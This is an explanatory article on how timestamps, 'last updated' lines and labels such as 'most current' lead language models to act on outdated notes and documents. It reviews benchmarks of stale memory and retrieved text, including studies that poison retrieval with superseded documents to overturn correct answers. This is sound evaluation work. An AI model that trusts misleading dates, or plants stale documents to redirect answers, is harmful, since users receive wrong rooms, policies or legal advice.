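# How dates and other signs of recency make outdated information look current to language models

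## What a date says about a text, and what it does not

Language models answer many questions from text they read at the time, such as web pages, company documents, or notes they saved in earlier conversations. Much of this text carries a date, and a recent date can make outdated content look current. In a test from *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a calendar correctly listed a meeting in Room B, while an outdated note with a later date listed Room A. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose Room A.

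The note is stale (or superseded) content, which means it was once true or valid but has since been replaced. Its date is a recency cue, which is anything attached to content that suggests the content is new, such as a timestamp, the words "last updated", or the label "most current".

Relying on dates is generally sensible. Prices and laws change, and a later writer has had the chance to take the change into account. If two statements about the same changeable thing disagree, and nothing else separates them, the later one is more likely to be right. A system also needs to know when a document appeared to interpret words such as "today" and "next week", as Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues explain in *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of question answering about time. And the wording of a text seldom reveals its age. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) reports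 that, in a series of Wikipedia snapshots, fewer than 2.5% of articles mentioned the year of the snapshot.

A date is evidence that a sentence is still true only if the date is correct, it applies to that sentence and not just to the page around it, the writer checked the sentence that day, and nothing relevant has changed since. Any of these conditions can fail without the date looking wrong. In its guidance for website owners, Google asks for the date a page was published or updated, not the date of the events it describes. The date Google shows in search results is only an estimate, because every signal it could use is prone to error.

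### The several dates of one document

Suppose an online shop publishes its refund policy on 1 March 2023, giving customers 30 days to return goods. On 10 June 2025 it publishes a second page that cuts the window to 14 days for purchases made from 1 July 2025, but it leaves the first page up. In February 2026 an employee corrects a phone number on the old page, and the site's software puts a new "last updated" date at the top. A search system fetches the old page in September, and in December a customer asks the shop's chatbot how long she has to return shoes she bought the day before.

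| Term | Meaning | The old refund page |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | When the text first appeared | 1 March 2023 |
| Revision date | When someone last changed it | 3 February 2026 |
| Collection date | When a system fetched or stored it | 20 September 2026 |
| Evaluation date | The day of the question, as given to the model | 1 December 2026 |
| Validity interval | The period during which a statement holds | Purchases from 1 March 2023 to 30 June 2025 |

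The day on which a validity interval ends is its validity boundary, here 30 June 2025. It can't be determined from any of the other four dates. If the chatbot's search sorts the two pages by revision date, the outdated page ranks first, because the 14-day page hasn't been revised since June 2025. Sorting by publication date gives the right result, but only because the shop happened to write a new page. If it had edited the old one instead, the current rule would have a publication date from 2023. The evaluation date can also be missing, because a model has no clock and can use the current date only if the software around it puts that date in the prompt.

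A validity interval applies to a single statement, whereas the other dates usually apply to a whole page. This difference matters most for rules that change by amendment. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026), whose examples include the same cut from 30 to 14 days, points out that an amended law or policy keeps most of its text and changes a few clauses. Clauses in one document can therefore have different validity intervals, and a single date at the top cannot be right for all of them. The paper also distinguishes the time when a document enters a database from the times its clauses refer to, and the time when a question is asked from the time it refers to. Someone who asks today what tuition cost in 2015 needs the 2015 fee list, even if newer ones exist.

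A text can therefore be new and wrong. The refund page is one example, and copies of old pages are another. *Dated Data* (2024) examined collections of text used to train language models. Many of them draw on Common Crawl, an archive that repeatedly copies a large part of the public web. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contained many versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016. In RedPajama, an open training set that also includes Wikipedia's own 2023 snapshot, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Copies on other websites are part of the reason. Another training set still contained near-copies of Wikipedia articles after its makers had removed every page from Wikipedia's own site. A crawler that fetches such a copy today records today as its collection date.

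An old text can also still be valid. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university that lets students who enrolled before 2021 finish under the old graduation rules. A student from the 2020 intake who asks whether she needs a thesis should get her answer from the older document, even though a newer one covers the same subject. The refund policy works the same way. Someone who bought a coat on 25 June 2025 and asked about it two weeks later still had 30 days, because the purchase, not the question, has to fall inside the interval.

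A page with an old date can also contain newer information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the Google and DuckDuckGo filters that restrict results to pages from before a chosen day. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, searched for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model check every page for later information. It found some in 33% of the 38,879 pages from Google and in a similar share from DuckDuckGo. One page was marked "last updated" in 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Another was a 2016 article with no later information in its own text, but the list of related stories beside it included an item from December 2023. The percentages depend on the checking model's judgement. In a sample of 134 documents, its ratings of how serious the leak was matched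 human ratings 76% of the time, and most of the others differed by one step.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives much the same reasons for distrusting such filters. Site owners edit pages without updating the reported publication date, and search engines often have no reliable record of when a page first appeared.

### How dated text reaches a model

Training fixes a model's knowledge at some point in the past, and retraining it whenever the world changes would cost too much. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection for the documents most similar to the question in wording or meaning, and puts them into the model's prompt before the model answers. Software often adds a title, a source and a date to each document. But similarity does not reliably show which version of a document is in force. The 30-day and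 14-day refund pages share nearly all of their words and would get similar scores, so the model may receive both, with little except the number of days and the two dates to distinguish them.

In many search systems, a fast, rough search produces perhaps a hundred candidates, and a reranker then reads these more closely and reorders them before a model writes the answer. Increasingly, the reranker is also a language model. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, in which the prompt contains the question and a numbered batch of passages, and the model replies with the numbers in order of relevance. Since a long list does not fit into one prompt, the system works through it in overlapping batches. If a passage begins with a publication date, the model reads that date while ranking. A reranker cannot bring back a document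 that the first search missed, but it can rank the right one so low that the model writing the answer never receives it.

Agent memory is a more private source of dated text. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel, and its memory is the notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones. Hu and Ramachandran give a person's usual airline and default meeting room as typical examples. A note is normally dated when it is saved, so its date is a collection date. If a user mentions in passing in March an airline she stopped using in January, the agent may save it as her usual airline, with a March date. Memory software can also give an old fact a new date when it rewrites the note.

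### Two meanings of "recency bias"

Fang and colleagues use the phrase "recency bias" for a preference for text with a newer date. This is date recency bias when the preference goes beyond what relevance or truth warrants. Others use the phrase for a model's tendency to give more weight to the end of its prompt, which it has read most recently. That is a position effect, meaning that an item's influence depends on where it stands in the prompt. Position effects can also favour items that come first.

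Software often lists messages and notes in order of time, so the newest item is also the last, and a model that picks it may be responding to the date, the position, or both. Separating the two effects requires changing date and position independently, which Hu and Ramachandran did in a test of four sizes of Qwen3. A later date on the stale note made all four models more likely to act on it. Placing the note first instead of last made the smallest model more likely to act on it, by 22 percentage points, and the two largest less likely, by 14 and 11 points. The position effect in the two largest models therefore fits the second meaning of "recency bias", a preference for the last item. The smallest model's preference for the first item did not recur when they repeated the test on Meta's Llama models.

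### How old pages get new dates

Some people change dates to deceive, but trivial edits also make many web pages look newer than they are. According to Fang and colleagues, most updates to web pages are minor, such as a corrected typo or a formatting change, yet they reset the "last updated" line. The measurements they cite are from 2004 and 2009, so the exact proportion today is uncertain. Site owners were still making such updates in February 2025, when Gary Illyes of Google complained that some had changed the copyright year at the foot of their pages from 2024 to 2025 and then reported the pages as modified. The search news site Search Engine Roundtable recorded his complaint in *Google: Don't Update Lastmod Date With Copyright Date Changes* (2025). Google had already added a rule to its documentation in June 2024, which Search Engine Roundtable quoted at the time, that a change to the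 main text or the links normally counts as a significant update but a new copyright date does not.

Website software can give a page the wrong date even when nobody has edited the page. Many websites offer search engines a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can give a modification date for each. Microsoft studied the sites indexed by its search engine, Bing, and found that 84% of sitemaps contained these dates, and that 18% of those sitemaps had them wrong. The usual error was to give every page the date on which the software had generated the sitemap, according to Bing's *The Importance of Setting the "lastmod" Tag in Your Sitemap*.

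A server can also send a modification date with a page, in a line called Last-Modified, which about 17% of the responses in Common Crawl include. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, compared this date with the time of fetching for 7.4 million pages that the crawler had visited on two days in September 2023. The two times matched to the second in 53% of cases and were within three seconds of each other in 70%. Smaller clusters lay exactly one, four or five hours before the fetch, or one or two hours after it, as one would expect from servers that give local time without naming the time zone. Thompson attributes the near matches to servers that now assemble many pages when a visitor requests them and report that moment as the time of modification. For these pages, the revision date is in effect a collection date. The comparison does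 not show how much of their text was old, since a newly assembled page can contain an article of any age.

Search engines have some defence against misleading dates because they visit the same page repeatedly and can compare what they find. Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023) warns that if a page last changed seven years ago but its sitemap keeps giving yesterday's date, Google will eventually stop believing the site's dates. Bing may also disregard dates that always match the current day. In July 2026, a site owner whose software had produced wrong dates because of a bug asked whether it would be better to give none, and Illyes replied that it probably would, according to Search Engine Roundtable. A language model that receives one copy of a page in its prompt has no earlier copies to compare it with.

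### The United Airlines story of September 2008

People and much simpler software made the same mistake long before language models. On 10 December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* published an article on the bankruptcy of UAL, the parent company of United Airlines. Nearly six years later, early on Sunday 7 September 2008, a link to it appeared in a box of popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), written by a manager at Google, describes what happened next. The link had not been there when Google's crawler visited the business section nineteen minutes earlier, so the crawler treated it as new and followed it. The article had no dateline, but that day's date appeared at the top of the page. Google News treated the article as new and indexed it under the date of the crawl.

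The story then went unnoticed for about 33 hours, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On Monday morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter on the bonds of troubled companies, found it through a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008". The newsletter's publisher told the *Los Angeles Times* that the reporter thought the story was new because of its date, and because the page around it was current and included an item on Hurricane Ike (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, 2008). At 10:53 the reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg's financial terminals.

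Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed the trading that followed. UAL's shares stood at $11.85 when the summary went out, began to fall steeply at about 10:57, and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's closing price. Nasdaq halted trading a few minutes later but let the trades made at the bottom stand. Bloomberg published United's denial at 11:16 and trading resumed at 12:30, but the shares still closed 11.2% down and took about a week to return to the level the economists' model predicted.

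At first, the newspaper's owner and Google each blamed the other's website for reviving the story. The *Sun-Sentinel* soon admitted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, that it had republished an archive story without the 2002 date. A close reader could have noticed that the story was old. As Carvalho and colleagues note, it gave United's share price as 97 cents, but the shares had opened at around $12 on the morning of 8 September.

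## How models choose between an old note and a current record

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran give language models prompts that contain an outdated note and the correct current value, and the model has to act on one of them. Like the reporter who revived the United Airlines story, the models could have noticed that a text was out of date. An earlier benchmark of 400 scenarios, *STALE* (2026), showed that AI agents often act on memories that later events have invalidated. The best model tested scored 55.2%. Hu and Ramachandran also examine how the damage from an outdated note depends on the size of the model, and which features of the note cause it.

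### Models, scenarios and scoring

The main tests used four Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models with more parameters are usually more capable. All four models come from one family, so differences between them are more likely to reflect size than design. They ran without "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They always produced the most probable next word, which removes chance variation between runs.

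The benchmark has 300 scenarios, each a short template filled with particular rooms, airlines, cities or people. Half form the Benefit suite, in which the model needs its memory. For example, it can't book "my usual airline" unless the airline has been stored. The other half form the Safety suite, in which a tool such as a calendar supplies the correct value in every prompt, so the model can answer correctly without its memory. Hu and Ramachandran read all 300 scenarios before finalizing the set to make sure each had exactly one correct action.

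Every scenario comes in four versions, in which the memory is empty, holds the correct value, holds an outdated value, or holds both. In the Safety suite's scenario with the two meeting rooms, the calendar entry stays the same in all four versions and only the stored notes change.

The model chooses one of three actions, and a program, rather than a second language model, checks the choice against the correct answer. A small model may favour whichever option comes first, so each scenario runs three times, with the options rotated by one place each time, and the score is the average. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

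Two quantities come out of this. Stale-value reliance is the probability that the model takes the action the outdated value calls for:

reliance = P(â = a_stale)

Here â is the model's action and a_stale is the outdated one. The second quantity compares accuracy with and without the stored note, scenario by scenario:

Δ_mem = accuracy with the note − accuracy with no memory

A negative Δ_mem is net harm. A value of −0.18, for instance, means that the note cost the model 18 percentage points of accuracy.

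The two quantities can differ widely. A model that follows the stale note every time has a reliance of 1.00. If it would have been right in 37% of cases without the note, its accuracy falls by 37 percentage points. If it would have been right in every case, its accuracy falls by 100 points. At the same reliance, the note therefore does more harm to a model that is more accurate without it.

### When the note is all there is

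In the Benefit suite, the smallest model acted on the stale value in 92% of cases, the next smallest in 99%, and the two largest in 100%. Without any memory, the models were right 35% to 37% of the time, which is about chance. The stale note lowered their accuracy by 33 to 37 points, to near zero.

This result shows that models of all four sizes use a stored value when they have nothing to compare it with. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust at every size, which seems too harsh. The prompts contained no current information besides the note, so nothing in them showed that the airline had changed, and a human assistant with the same note would have booked the same flight.

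When memory held both the outdated and the current value, the two smaller models chose the outdated one half the time, as often as if they had picked at random. The 4-billion-parameter model chose it in 1% of cases, and the 8-billion-parameter model never did. In one scenario, memory held both Delta, the correct airline, and United, the old one, and the smallest model booked United.

### Four levels of plausibility

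The Safety suite measures harm more cleanly because the correct value is always in the prompt. Without a note, every model was right at least 98% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then added a stale note and made it look increasingly credible over four levels, for example by making it appear more recent. The table shows stale-value reliance at each level.

| Model | Level 0 (plain stale note) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
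|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A plain stale note harmed only the smallest model, which lost 18 points. At level 1, the two small models followed the note in nearly half of the scenarios, while the two large ones mostly relied on the tool. At level 2, the large models followed the note more often than the small ones. At level 3, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the note in every scenario, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. In one scenario, the gate information listed B12 and the note listed A4, and the model sent the traveller to A4. In another, the authoritative record listed the user's location as Austin, but the model acted on a note that listed Dallas.

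The paper also reports a threshold for each model, the first level at which the harm is statistically distinguishable from zero. It is level 0 for the smallest model and level 1 for the other three. The threshold doesn't show how often a model follows the note. At level 1, both the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models had crossed their thresholds, but the smaller of the two followed the note in 43% of cases and the larger in 2%.

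Believing the later note can be reasonable. Someone who writes "meeting in Room A" the day after a calendar entry was made may know of a change that the calendar has missed. In the benchmark, the tool is correct in every scenario, but a model can learn that only from the way the prompt presents the tool. This makes it somewhat questionable to count belief in the note as an error at level 3. But at level 0 the three larger models sided with the tool almost every time, so the prompt did give them enough to tell which source was better. They stopped siding with the tool when the note's appearance changed, although the tool and its contents stayed the same.

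### Separating the four cues

The levels raise the note's plausibility in steps, but they can't show how much of the effect comes from the date. To measure that, Hu and Ramachandran used a factorial design, which tests every combination of settings. They varied the stale note's label, date, source authority, and position in the prompt, with two settings for each. This gives 16 versions of each of the 150 Safety scenarios, or 2,400 cases per model.

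The main effect of a feature is the average reliance in the eight versions with the misleading setting minus the average in the eight with the other setting. For the date, the misleading setting is a stale note dated later than the current record, and the other setting is a stale note dated earlier. Each group of eight contains every combination of label, source and position, so those three features cancel out.

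| Feature of the stale note | Comparison setting | Setting expected to mislead | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Under a "NOTES" label | No label | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Date | Older than the current record | Newer than the current record | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Source authority | Plain source | Official-sounding source | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
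| Position | Last | First | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The date affects the two larger models more than any other factor. Giving the stale note a newer date raised the 8-billion-parameter model's reliance on it by 56 percentage points on average, and direct tests between sizes confirm that the effect is stronger in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model responded more to a missing label, which raised its reliance on the note by 39 points, than to a newer date, which raised it by 15.

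The 95% intervals extend at most 0.05 to either side of these figures, and only the interval for the position effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter model includes zero. These intervals treat scenarios as independent, but many scenarios share a template. When Hu and Ramachandran resampled whole families of templates, the intervals became up to 2.2 times as wide, but every significant effect remained significant. They describe the analysis as exploratory, meaning they did not register the hypotheses in advance.

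It is surprising that the source has so little effect, since it is often a better guide than the date. A calendar system will have the right room even if it was last updated a week ago. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar ranking of cues from a different kind of test. Models received a series of measurements and a written summary that supported opposite forecasts. In one test the two sources covered different periods and carried timestamps. In another they covered the same period, but one had missing values or a warning that its observations were incomplete or corrupted. The models, which included four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, followed the timestamps more consistently than the signs of unreliability. The newer source was always correct in the timestamp test, so the models were right to follow it, and the finding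 concerns only how much weight they give to dates compared with reliability.

Averaging over eight versions can also hide differences between them. A main effect of 0.12 could mean that a feature adds 12 points everywhere, or that it adds a lot in some combinations and nothing in others. For example, the main effect of the source is nearly the same at all four model sizes, but when the researchers looked only at cases with neutral dates, they found a smaller effect that grew with model size. The averages hid this trend because they included cases in which the date already pushed the model toward one choice or the other. The figure of 0.56 for the date is also an average and doesn't describe any particular prompt.

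### One day newer is enough

Hu and Ramachandran varied how much newer the stale note was than the current record. Models' reliance on the note jumped as soon as it was one day newer, and a larger gap added little. If the models used dates as graded evidence, a one-day difference should count for little and a one-year difference for more. A separate probe confirmed that the larger models read the timestamps correctly.

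A one-day difference is almost no evidence of which of two statements is true, so a step this sharp suggests that the models follow a simple rule of preferring the later item. It also means that a small accident can trigger the error. If the refund chatbot treated dates as these models did, correcting the phone number on the old page one day after the new policy appeared would have misled it nearly as much as doing so eight months later.

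Putting the label back on the stale note removed the step, even though the label only identifies the text as a note and doesn't mark it as out of date. The factorial figures show that the label doesn't always cancel the effect of the date. Eight of the sixteen versions kept the label. If it always cancelled the effect, the effect would be zero in half of the comparisons and at most 1.00 in the other half, so the average could not exceed 0.50. The measured average for the 8-billion model is 0.56, so a newer date must still have misled it in some labelled versions. The full protection in the step test probably depended on the settings of the other features.

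"Later wins" may not describe the rule correctly. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page with the time of each revision, and changed only the collection dates. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one, revised on 8 July, listed the Boston Bruins. In one condition, the older version had a collection date of 16 July and the newer one 17 July. In the other, these dates were swapped.

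On 595 pages, five models with openly available weights were 38 to 51 percentage points less accurate when the older version carried the date in the question than when the newer version did. The older version's date was the earlier of the two collection dates in this condition, so choosing the later date would have led to the right answer, but the models tended to follow the date that matched the question. Oh and colleagues also used pairs of dates such as 15 and 16 July, so that the matching date was the later one. Accuracy still fell by 29 to 40 points on the 497 pages that allowed this test. Swapping dates that were far from the one in the question had much smaller effects.

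Hu and Ramachandran's step test varied the gap between the dates of the note and the record. A note newer than the record is usually also closer to the day the user asks, so the test does not show which of these leads models to favor the note. If models favor whichever text is newer, any later date on an old text is dangerous. If they favor the text dated closest to the time the user is asking about, the most dangerous date is the one closest to that time, which for most everyday questions is today.

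### When an old value wins without a newer date

Models can give an outdated answer even when no date is false. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number means a newer fact, which replaces any older one. With the latest fact and three unrelated statements in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All of the two models' 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value.

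Here the models chose the old answer even though the recency cue pointed to the right one. A likely reason is that the benchmark invents its updates, so the obsolete statement often agrees with what a model learned in training and the latest one contradicts it. In one example, the memory first correctly lists Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and later lists Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of familiar facts from the effect of obsolescence. The room numbers and departure gates in the Safety suite avoid this problem, because a model cannot have learned details such as the location of a fictional meeting in training.

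A second experiment on the same four Qwen3 models shows how much the form of the current evidence matters. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, studied agents that hand part of a task to another agent along with their working notes. A typical prompt lists purchases and asks which category has the highest total. The groceries cost $40 and $30, and the restaurant meals cost $50, $25 and $40. In an earlier note, groceries have the highest total, which was true before the later meals. The purchases alone are enough to work out the answer, and the old note has no newer date to make it look current.

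When the prompt also contained a correct note, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models chose the outdated answer in only 3% and 2% of cases, even with the stale note repeated 32 times. The two smaller models chose it in 45% and 51%. When the prompt contained the purchases but no correct note, all four models usually followed the stale note, in 69%, 97%, 90% and 94% of cases from smallest to largest. The 8-billion-parameter model was 84% accurate when it saw only the purchases, but 6% accurate when it also saw the stale notes.

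The larger models compared two stated conclusions well but seldom checked a single conclusion against the facts behind it. The Safety suite tests the comparison, which is the easier task, because its tool gives the answer outright, as a room or a gate. The low reliance at level 0 may not carry over to agents that must work out the current value from raw records.

### Memory, document or earlier message

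A model might trust an item more when it is called a "memory", since it could treat its own notes as more dependable than a stranger's text. To test this, Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item from the Safety suite as a memory, a document, or an earlier message, and kept everything else the same. The table gives stale-value reliance.

| Model | Memory | Document | Earlier message |
|---|---|---|---|
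| 0.6 billion | 0.307 | 0.618 | 0.218 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.009 |
| 4 billion | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| 8 billion | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The three smaller models followed the item more often when it was called a document than when it was called a memory, though for the 8-billion-parameter model the difference is within the margin of error. Hu and Ramachandran conclude that stale memory is one case of a wider problem with stale evidence, which would include retrieved web pages and company files. The evidence for this is strong for the smallest model, because calling the item a document doubled its reliance on it. The two largest models hardly ever followed the item, whatever it was called, so the control is little help in judging whether they would follow a document with a misleadingly recent date more or less often than a memory with the same date.

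### Checks on other people's data

Hu and Ramachandran wrote the templates for their own test, so a quirk in the templates may have produced the result. To check this, they repeated their measurements on two existing datasets.

The first, RGB, comes from *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023). One part contains questions that ChatGPT could answer without help, and web documents in which the researchers had replaced the correct answers with wrong ones by hand. The six models originally tested tended to rely on the altered documents even when warned that the documents might contain errors.

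On RGB, the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters gave the altered answer in 81%, 91% and 83% of cases, so reliance on the altered documents hardly depended on size. But the harm grew with size. Without any document, the three models answered 4%, 19% and 41% of the questions correctly. The altered documents did not measurably reduce the smallest model's accuracy, but they reduced the 4-billion model's by 14 points and the 8-billion model's by 32. This is consistent with the formulas above, since a model can lose only the answers it would otherwise have got right.

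The main benchmark accepts only a choice among three actions, so a model cannot reply that the calendar and the note disagree and ask which is right, as a useful assistant might. RGB also allowed a test without answer options. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its answers freely, it repeated the altered answer in 90% of cases and lost 37 of its 41 points. This suggests that the closed format did not create the problem, at least where the wrong text was the only text the model was given.

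The second dataset, MisBench, comes from *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than ten million pieces of false text, which a Llama model wrote in six styles, including a news report, a Wikipedia entry and a blog. The Qwen3 models knew almost none of the facts involved, so the false text could hardly lower their accuracy, but the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models accepted the false claim in 94% and 91% of cases. Style had a modest effect, which fits the weak effect of source authority in the factorial. For any one model, reliance varied by no more than 19 points across the six styles, and models relied least on the blog style in all eight combinations of model and question type.

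Neither RGB nor MisBench tests a newer date on an old note. RGB sets a wrong document against the model's own knowledge, with no current record in the prompt. MisBench creates conflicts about time by adding future start and end dates to a false claim, so that a model's existing knowledge is less likely to interfere. Peng and colleagues found that models recognised these claims as misinformation more readily than plain factual errors. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B knew the true answer, it recognised 48% of the single-fact claims with future dates and 14% of the undated ones. The future dates may have made the claims easier to recognise as false. The outside data therefore confirm that these models readily accept a wrong text, but the evidence on dates comes from the Safety scenarios, which the researchers also ran on three Llama models with broadly similar results.

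### Larger models and working agents

The four models are small by current standards. Hu and Ramachandran chose them partly because each fits on a slice of one graphics processor. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models in the Qwen3 family with up to 235 billion parameters. An increase in the date effect from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters doesn't show that the effect keeps growing in larger models.

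Tests on larger models have given mixed results. In the experiment with collection dates, the swap reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B from 77% to 28%, even though it is nine times the size of the largest model in *The Memory Trust Gap*. But Oh and colleagues found only small effects on the same Wikipedia task in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the leading commercial models of late 2026.

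Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented cases in which two sources report different states of affairs. They varied the time of the reported events separately from the order of the text. Changing the time shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 percentage points, Qwen3.5-27B's by 52.3 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 25.3. Time was a legitimate clue in these cases, so a large shift does not indicate an error, but it shows that some leading models still choose almost entirely by time when the evidence conflicts. When the prompt included a trusted record of the state at the relevant time, 11 of the 13 models were right in at least 96% of cases. That setup resembles level 0 of the Safety suite. The suite's higher levels also put a misleading later date on the competing reports, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

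All these experiments also use fixed prompts. The researchers write the note, choose its date and put it in the prompt, and the model answers once. A working agent decides what to save, a search component retrieves some of those notes, and the agent may be able to check the calendar again before it books the room. A reliance of 1.00 at level 3 is the error rate once a convincing stale note is in the prompt. How often such a note reaches the prompt in practice depends on the software that stores, dates and retrieves notes, which the benchmark does not include.

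## Why models read dates but misjudge whether a text still applies

In most of the experiments above, dates could help a model choose between two conflicting statements. Often, though, a search returns a single dated page, and the model has to decide whether the page's advice still holds on the day of the question. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 real reversals, cases in which official sources have changed their answer. Of these, 87 came from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy.

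For four decades, US courts followed the Chevron doctrine, under which they deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A 2015 text that describes the doctrine as current law was still right in 2023 but is wrong today, even though the text hasn't changed.

### What one outdated document does

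Each reversal comes with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer, and a document in support of each answer. The documents derive from dated official sources, but they are very short, little more than a year and a recommendation. The model first answers without any document. If it is right, the researchers add the outdated document and ask again. The poisoning rate is the share of right answers that this turns into errors:

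P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over every question i in E

E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without a document, ŷᵢ is its answer to question i with the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket is 1 if ŷᵢ is wrong and 0 if it is right.

The poisoning rate counts only the questions that the model originally answered correctly, so questions it already got wrong can't inflate the rate. This also makes the rate larger than the fall in accuracy. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then gets 15 of those wrong, its poisoning rate is 25%, but its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points.

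On the medical questions, a header gave the document's year, and the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document. The outdated document still overturned 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) from Llama-3.1-8B and 19 of 51 (37%) from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

Given the same instruction and an up-to-date document, four of six models gave the current answer to all 87 medical questions, and the other two missed one each. The models were therefore much better at using a document than at recognizing when to disregard it.

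Poisoning rates varied widely by subject. In tests of four models on four subjects, all with the instruction to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B had both the highest rate (91%, in medicine) and the lowest (17%, in software). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly on its own. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues treat the three smaller samples as stress tests because they are too small to give reliable rates.

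A language model classified the written answers as current, superseded or unclear. It matched the final human labels for 185 of 200 answers. The two people who first labelled those answers had agreed on only 76% of them, so some were hard to classify.

### What the words "most current" add

Ahmed and colleagues tested a verbal recency cue by combining two headers with two kinds of prompt. They used the medical questions that each model had answered correctly without a document. The neutral header described the text as documentation from a certain year, while the other gave the same year but called it the "most current" documentation. Half of the prompts also told the model to follow the documentation if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The table gives the poisoning rates.

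| Header | Told to follow the document? | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Most current" | No | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Neutral | Yes | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| "Most current" | Yes | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Without the instruction, the "most current" header made another 12 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 answers wrong, while the change in Llama-3.1-8B was too small to distinguish from chance. With the instruction, the header made one more of Qwen2.5-7B's answers wrong and none of Llama-3.1-8B's. The instruction had the larger effect. Under the neutral header, it made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none.

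Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the label does not cause the poisoning. Poisoning does occur without the label, but in the prompts that left the model free to judge the document, it rose from 0.37 to 0.61 with the label, which is a large increase. The "most current" version also introduced the old advice with the words "Recommended approach", which the neutral version left out, so part of the rise could come from the advice sounding more like an official recommendation.

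### The same document on two dates

The poisoning rate compares answers with and without a document, so it can't show whether a model considers the date of the question. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 reversals for which official sources clearly establish the validity boundary, the date when the old advice stopped applying. For each reversal, they wrote two prompts with the same old document, question, answer options and instructions. Only the evaluation date differed, falling before the boundary in one prompt and after it in the other.

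A model that takes account of the date should give the old answer in the first case and the current answer in the second. The applicability gap measures how far it does so:

G = (rate of old answers while the document is valid) − (rate of old answers after it has expired)

In the Chevron doctrine example, the document is the text from 2015, the question is whether a court should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and the evaluation date is 1 March 2023 or 1 March 2025. The old answer is "yes" and the current answer is "no". A model that answers yes for 2023 and no for 2025 scores 1 − 0 = 1 on this item. A model that answers yes for both dates scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that has learned of the 2024 decision and applies it to 2023 as well answers no for both dates and scores 0 − 0 = 0. A low gap therefore means that the date made little difference, but it doesn't show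 which answer the model kept giving.

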